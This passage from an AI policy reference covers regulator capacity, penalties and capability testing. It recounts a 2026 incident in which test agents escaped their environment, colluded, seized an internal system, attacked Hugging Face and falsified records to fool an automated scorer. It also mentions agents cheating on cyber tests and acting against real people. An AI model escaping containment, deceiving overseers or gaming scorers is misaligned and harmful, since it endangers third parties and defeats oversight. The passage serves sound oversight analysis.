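The British and American institutes test models through agreements with developers, and the developers have fixed some of the problems the institutes found. An institute without legal powers can also concentrate on research and testing instead of preparing evidence for court. But a developer can withhold a model or limit the tests, and it has the most reason to do so when it expects bad results.

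Until August 2026, the EU also depended on companies' goodwill. When OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model earlier that year, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that European regulators could get hands-on access only if companies volunteered it. The Commission can now require access, so its enforcement is limited more by its staff than by its powers.

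### How far 36 people can stretch

The coverage formula from the start of this reference shows how tight that limit is. Assume that 36 people each work 1,600 hours a year and do nothing but review models. They have

36 × 1,600 = 57,600 hours

If a review takes 1,500 hours, a little under one person's working year, the staff can complete 57,600 / 1,500 ≈ 38 reviews a year. That would just cover the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above the EU threshold in mid-2025.

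The table varies the number of models and the depth of review. A 500-hour review might consist of reading the developer's documents and rerunning a few standard tests, while 4,000 hours is about what a $1 million audit would buy at $250 an hour. The last row uses 165 models, the median of the April 2025 forecast for the end of 2028.

| Models to review in a year | 500 hours each | 1,500 hours each | 4,000 hours each |
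|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 75 | 100% | 51% | 19% |
| 165 | 70% | 23% | 9% |

To review all 165 models for 1,500 hours each, the unit would need 155 people, more than the entire AI Office had in the first half of 2026. The last row is too pessimistic, because an authority wouldn't have to review every older model again each year. But the assumption that staff do nothing else is far too optimistic. If requests, incident reports, disputed classifications and legal work take a third of their time, the unit can complete only about 26 reviews a year.

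The formula also treats all hours as interchangeable, but cybersecurity specialists can't use their spare time to judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If a unit has two biologists, and each model needs 200 hours of their combined work, it can complete 16 full reviews a year, however many other staff it hires.

### When a penalty deters

An authority that reviews only some models relies on the others' developers to obey because they fear getting caught. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from the breach:

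p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authority detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain. If a breach saves $5 million and the penalty is $15 million, the company will comply only if p is above one third.

A $1 million state penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $500 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could be fined $15 million or slightly more there. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the state penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU maximum is $600 million.

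The next table gives the lowest probability of punishment at which the maximum penalty would deter a single breach.

| Gain from the breach | State penalty of $1 million | EU fine, company earning $500 million | EU fine, company earning $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | Never deters | 33% | 0.8% |
| $100 million | Never deters | Never deters | 17% |

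The state penalty can deter a company from skipping minor paperwork, but it has little effect on decisions with a lot of money at stake, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. If an early release raised revenue by a tenth for one month, the company with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain about $167 million. Even the EU's maximum fine would outweigh that gain only if the chance of punishment were above 28%.

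These figures overstate the deterrent in one respect, because authorities rarely impose the maximum fine. An EU fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under the code of practice. A first fine might be a tenth of the maximum, and the chance of punishment would then have to be ten times as high to deter the company equally.

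State penalties can understate what a company stands to lose from a violation, since a public finding against it can also lose it customers, staff and insurance cover. One incident may also involve several violations in more than one state, and lawsuits may follow a fine. For a well-known company, these losses are probably larger than a state penalty. But they depend on publicity, so they do little to deter a breach that nobody discovers.

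The daily penalties in the Schatz–Warner bill would make a breach more expensive the longer a company hid it. At $250,000 a day, one violation would reach $15 million after 60 days and about $91 million after a year. For the $20 billion company, though, the penalty would take six and a half years to match the EU's maximum. A maximum set as a percentage of turnover also rises automatically as the industry grows, whereas lawmakers have to amend the law to raise a fixed sum.

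Penalties deter less as an authority reviews a smaller share of models. Suppose a review finds half of all serious breaches, and every breach it finds leads to a $15 million fine. With 75 models and 1,500-hour reviews, the unit covers 51% of the models, so a company that commits a serious breach faces a 26% chance of punishment and an expected fine of about $3.8 million. With 165 models, the same unit covers 23%, and the expected fine falls by more than half, to about $1.7 million, although the penalty is unchanged.

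Lawmakers could compensate with higher fines, but only up to a point. If a breach could cause damage far greater than the company's worth, no fine the company could pay would match it. Fines work better for enforcing steps that come before any harm, such as reporting and testing. An order to keep the model off the market suits the most dangerous cases because it doesn't depend on what the company can pay.

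### Ways to add capacity

Charging developers is the simplest way to pay for more staff. If each official costs €150,000 a year, the 119 extra people needed to review 165 models would cost about €18 million a year. Split equally among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, that is €1.5 million each. Anthropic spent more than that on computing every half hour, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller developers would pay less if the fee were based on revenue. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for supervising them.

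An authority funded by fees may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, as happens with auditors. This matters less if the law sets the fee and companies can't choose a different authority. Even with enough money, an authority will struggle to hire specialists quickly, because the companies it oversees compete for them and can pay much more.

Another option is to spend time where the risk is greatest. The unit could screen all 75 models for 100 hours each, which would take 7,500 hours, and use the remaining 50,100 hours for 33 full reviews. Suppose ten of the models have a serious problem. If the unit chose 33 models at random, it would include four or five of the ten on average, but a screening that ranked the models fairly well might put eight of them in the top 33. Mätzler reports that the Commission's first requests followed a similar approach, with additional questions for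 providers of systemic-risk models. As with inspections, the unit should still choose some models at random.

Authorities can also share work. Suppose the EU, Britain and the United States each spend 1,500 hours on the same model, including 1,000 hours on tests that all three need. If one of them ran those tests for everyone, the total would fall from 4,500 hours to 2,500. Security restrictions and the terms on which companies grant access make this difficult. A European official might also hesitate to order a recall based on a test that another government ran.

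Sharing is easier inside the EU. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. According to the European Commission, the Act's scientific panel has 60 members and held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel's expertise includes measuring compute, which could help officials check a developer's figures.

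However, the panel's members have other jobs, and the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, also let national authorities ask for their help. If each of the 60 members gave 20 eight-hour days a year, they would provide 9,600 hours, about as many as six full-time staff would work. They are mainly useful for their rare expertise and for alerting the Commission to models it has missed.

An authority could complete more reviews by delegating them to outside experts. The EU's procedure lets the Commission keep a standing list of experts and pick from it without a new competition each time. If an official needed 300 hours to plan a delegated review, check the evidence and decide how to respond, 36 people could oversee 192 reviews a year instead of carrying out 38 themselves. There are too few qualified auditors for that today. Officials also need enough expertise to notice a poor review, so an authority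 that delegated everything could soon lose the ability to supervise the work.

AI systems would be the cheapest extra reviewers, but their usefulness depends on the task. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' judgement of safety research by having them choose the better of two research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would average 50% and, with only 92 pairs, would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

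Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026), and they did no better. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. Models improved greatly at many other tasks over the same period, so a regulator can't assume that a more capable model will be a better judge of safety work. The task is also hard, since the human estimate of 77% means that even experts would often disagree about which proposal is better.

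Much of a regulator's work is more routine than this. An AI system could compare a developer's computing records with its list of declared models, find missing sections in a safety framework, or sort incident reports by type. Officials can measure its accuracy by planting errors. If they alter 100 entries in a set of files and the system finds 95, it misses roughly 5% of errors of that kind, and officials can recheck a sample of the rest by hand. They can't test its judgment of whether a safety argument is convincing in this way, because nobody has a set of known correct answers to compare it with.

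An authority would also have to choose its AI reviewer carefully. A model from the company under review might be biased in favor of that company's work, and sending confidential files to a competitor's model could expose trade secrets. Running an open model on the authority's own computers avoids sharing files with a competitor and reduces the risk of bias, but the model would probably be some months behind the ones it was checking.

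Fees and a good screening system are the most promising first steps for the EU, because neither depends on new technology or a large supply of auditors. AI systems can do some of the reading, which would give staff more time for decisions that models still make poorly.

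## Capability gains between audits and inside companies

An authority that reviewed every model once a year could still miss much of what changes between reviews. Officials can extrapolate gradual gains in efficiency, but some abilities appear suddenly, and others exist inside a company before any outsider sees them. Both happened with hacking abilities in 2026.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

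The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

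AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no weakness for models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI published the first results on 1 December.

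| OpenAI model | Runs that beat Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. A real company whose staff respond to alarms would be harder to break into. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol had no safeguards either, and it still failed every time.

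Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found a smaller jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. An auditor could therefore have measured a large gain or a much larger one, depending on the test.

### What a yearly check would have missed

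AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the length doubles every d months, it grows over T months by a factor of

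2^(T / d)

Between one annual audit and the next, tasks become about 5.9 times as long if d = 4.7 and 2.8 times as long if d = 8.

Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI in July 2026 and correctly reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into a network like Zero Energy. By the next audit, in July 2027, customers would have had at least seven months of access to models that could break into one. Yearly reviews of the law have the same problem. If California's officials had finished their first recommendations on the compute threshold in November 2026, they would have missed AISI's results, and their next recommendations aren't due until January 2028.

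Other developers may also catch up within the year. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this finding can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. If the shorter lag held for GPT-6.2 Astra, an open model would match its hacking ability by about mid-2027, before the first compulsory audit in Illinois.

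Tests go out of date too. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on the range, which puts its success rate there at 78% or higher with 95% confidence. Those runs don't show how much harder a network it could beat. To find out, AISI needs a harder range, and the last one took five months to build.

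### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Employees may use an internal model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. During that time, the company learns what the model can do, but customers, outside evaluators and rivals cannot test it.

The American state laws require large frontier developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell which internal models they cover.

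The EU AI Act is less clear on whether it covers unreleased models. Andrš argues that it can, and considers the question especially important for AI systems that build their own successors, because much of that work takes place inside the developer.

Several parts of the Act support this reading:

- A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training ends, so some duties begin before release.
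- A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes. But the exemption applies only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot arguably fails that condition.
- Because the Commission counts versions built on one pre-training run as the same model, an internal version of a model already on sale may fall under the Act along with the public one.

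One argument against applying the EU AI Act to models used only inside companies is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most of the Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and a prototype that a few employees use in California has not obviously reached any market. A recital can help a court interpret the Act, but it can't create a duty that the articles lack. A broad reading would also cover many experimental versions that developers soon discard, far more than the AI Office could review.

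The argument for coverage is strong when a product depends on the internal model's work and weak when the model is a prototype under test. An incident in July 2026 involved both a prototype and a model already on sale.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking abilities of two models with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to do well on the test. Stan described it as the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

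One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few employees used. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to this internal model. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work with other agents. A regulator comparing the two models' size or training compute would probably have had little reason to worry more about the internal one.

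The table combines OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's disclosure and the dates of the outside investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal system during a hacking test; they let the test continue | OpenAI's security responders |
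| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of that system, and shut it down; hacking tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI's security responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party's AI agent, which it has reported to law enforcement | Police and the public |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI links the attack to its test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
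| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |
| 29 July | An outside investigation begins | METR and Redwood Research |
| 26 August | The investigators publish their report | The public |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own. For the last four of those days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not understand the importance of the agents' messages to each other.

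Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

The reporting rules might not have produced an earlier warning even if OpenAI had followed them perfectly. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, that deadline was 25 July, four days after the blog post. The Commission also couldn't enforce the Act's own reporting duty until 2 August, and it was unclear whether that duty covered the internal model.

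California's law didn't require a report either, as KQED found, though the state later sued OpenAI over the attack. The closest reporting category is deception that gets around a developer's controls, because the outside investigators later found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. But the agents' written reasoning indicated that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, and the law also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties had not yet begun.

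### What METR could and could not see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

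They had unusually deep access to a narrow subject. OpenAI gave them over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing agents' actions and the models' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for which the EU's legal position is clearest.

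OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. The investigators therefore did not check OpenAI's dates for its internal alerts, although those dates matter most for judging how well it responded. OpenAI did engage outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own inquiry.

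The investigators couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. They were also not asked to find out whether the model had contributed indirectly to products, for example by generating training data. The answer could help determine whether the EU AI Act covers such a model.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

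Another weakness was that the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, because three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators found several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had lied. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but it might not have been more accurate.

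Before the investigation, METR had proposed that independent researchers also trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months but said a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The July investigation was the narrower kind. Its findings became public 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure and explained the agents' behaviour much better than the company's first announcement had.

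### Why tests can understate ability

Testers can miss an ability because they give the model poor instructions or too few tools, or because they stop too early. According to a summary on its blog, AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the field seems to advance. Outside testers are particularly likely to face such limits because they depend on the developer for time and access. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

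Even a well-designed test can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20, the chance that it fails ten attempts in a row is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The testers would then probably report that the model can't do the task. An attacker who could afford 100 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost a few hundred dollars, roughly as much as the median runs on Zero Energy, many criminal groups could afford all 100.

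Flawed tasks can also hide an ability. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs in this hacking test, which OpenAI was running in July, are impossible to break into in the way the task requires. A perfect model that followed the rules would score only 60% to 70%, and a reader who didn't know this might conclude that it still had much room to improve.

Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a high score may partly reflect tricks that wouldn't work in a real attack. Its cyber ranges also lack human defenders. For release decisions, though, missing an ability is usually more dangerous than overstating one.

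### Checks triggered by a jump in capability

One remedy is to run a fixed set of automated tests on every new version of a model, including internal ones, and to start a full review whenever scores rise sharply. Such tests cost little to run, with twelve runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price costing about $2,000. The larger costs are building new tests when the old ones become too easy and paying people to interpret the results.

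This would probably have changed little in July. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of what the agents did together, so testing one agent at a time might have shown no jump in capability. The break-in also happened during a capability test, and more tests mean more chances for an escape. Government testers have had the same problem. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Triggered checks therefore need secure test sites and should include groups of agents.

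### Reports during training

A developer could also report to an authority while it trains a model. The abandoned American rule of 2024 would have required such reports every quarter. If 12 developers each filed four reports a year and an official spent ten hours reading each one, the work would take 480 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. Developers would spend more time than that preparing the reports, and some would object to revealing their plans.

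Officials could have learned from a quarterly report at the end of June that OpenAI had a highly persistent internal model and that agents had reached the internet without permission in May. They would have learned this only if the form included a question about unexpected behaviour and someone at OpenAI had connected the evidence. Having to file the report might have led the company to make that connection.

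A duty to report near misses within 72 hours would have been more useful. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal system, so its report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Officials would probably not have acted in time to prevent the attack. But when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, an authority holding OpenAI's report would have had reason to contact OpenAI. That was four days before OpenAI made the connection itself. The same authority would have needed to see both reports.

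### Safety margins in test results

A developer that uses a safety margin introduces protections before tests show that a model needs them. The size of the margin should depend on how much the tested ability could grow before the next test. Suppose a company decides that it needs its strictest security once a model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the company has to act before models reach that eight-hour threshold, as the table shows.

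| Time between tests | Growth before the next test | Task length at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 5.1 hours |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | 1.4 hours |

With a margin, the company sometimes protects itself against an ability that the model doesn't have, which slows research and delays releases. Frequent testing reduces this problem because it allows a smaller margin. However, the calculation assumes smooth growth, so the margin will be too small if the ability jumps.

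OpenAI has already applied a margin of this kind. Its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", covers models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. When early tests of Astra couldn't rule out that level, OpenAI increased its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it.

Of the four remedies, a margin would have had the most direct effect in July if it had also covered the test environment. OpenAI had let its agents fetch software through an internal system because many research tasks needed it. A company that assumed its model was a much better hacker than earlier tests suggested would have cut that connection during hacking tests, even though this would have made research slower and less convenient. OpenAI cut it after the attack. It also concluded that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the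 agents' activity as unsafe, so running that monitoring on internal tests would have been an easy precaution. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring agents' complete activity and requiring a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it.

### Auditors with standing access

An auditor with permanent access doesn't have to wait for an invitation. At the higher assurance levels, a company would pay several million dollars a year for this access, and the July investigation suggests that much of the money would go to computing. Three people working six eight-hour days at $250 an hour would cost $36,000, not counting the time they spent writing elsewhere. The AI agents that helped them used about $400,000 worth of computing, eleven times as much. Computing costs will grow fastest as developers run more agents.

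Standing access would have helped in July only if the auditor had automatically received security alerts, because nobody could have found the warning signs by browsing the activity of tens of thousands of agents. An auditor who received the 27 June alert would have had ten days before hacking tests resumed on 7 July to ask why staff had let the earlier test continue. After the attack, the auditor could also have examined the events in May and OpenAI's response, which METR's terms excluded.

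OpenAI could still have ignored the auditor's questions. To prevent the attack, an auditor would have needed the right to pause a test or a way to directly contact an authority with that right, and Illinois's audit law provides for neither.
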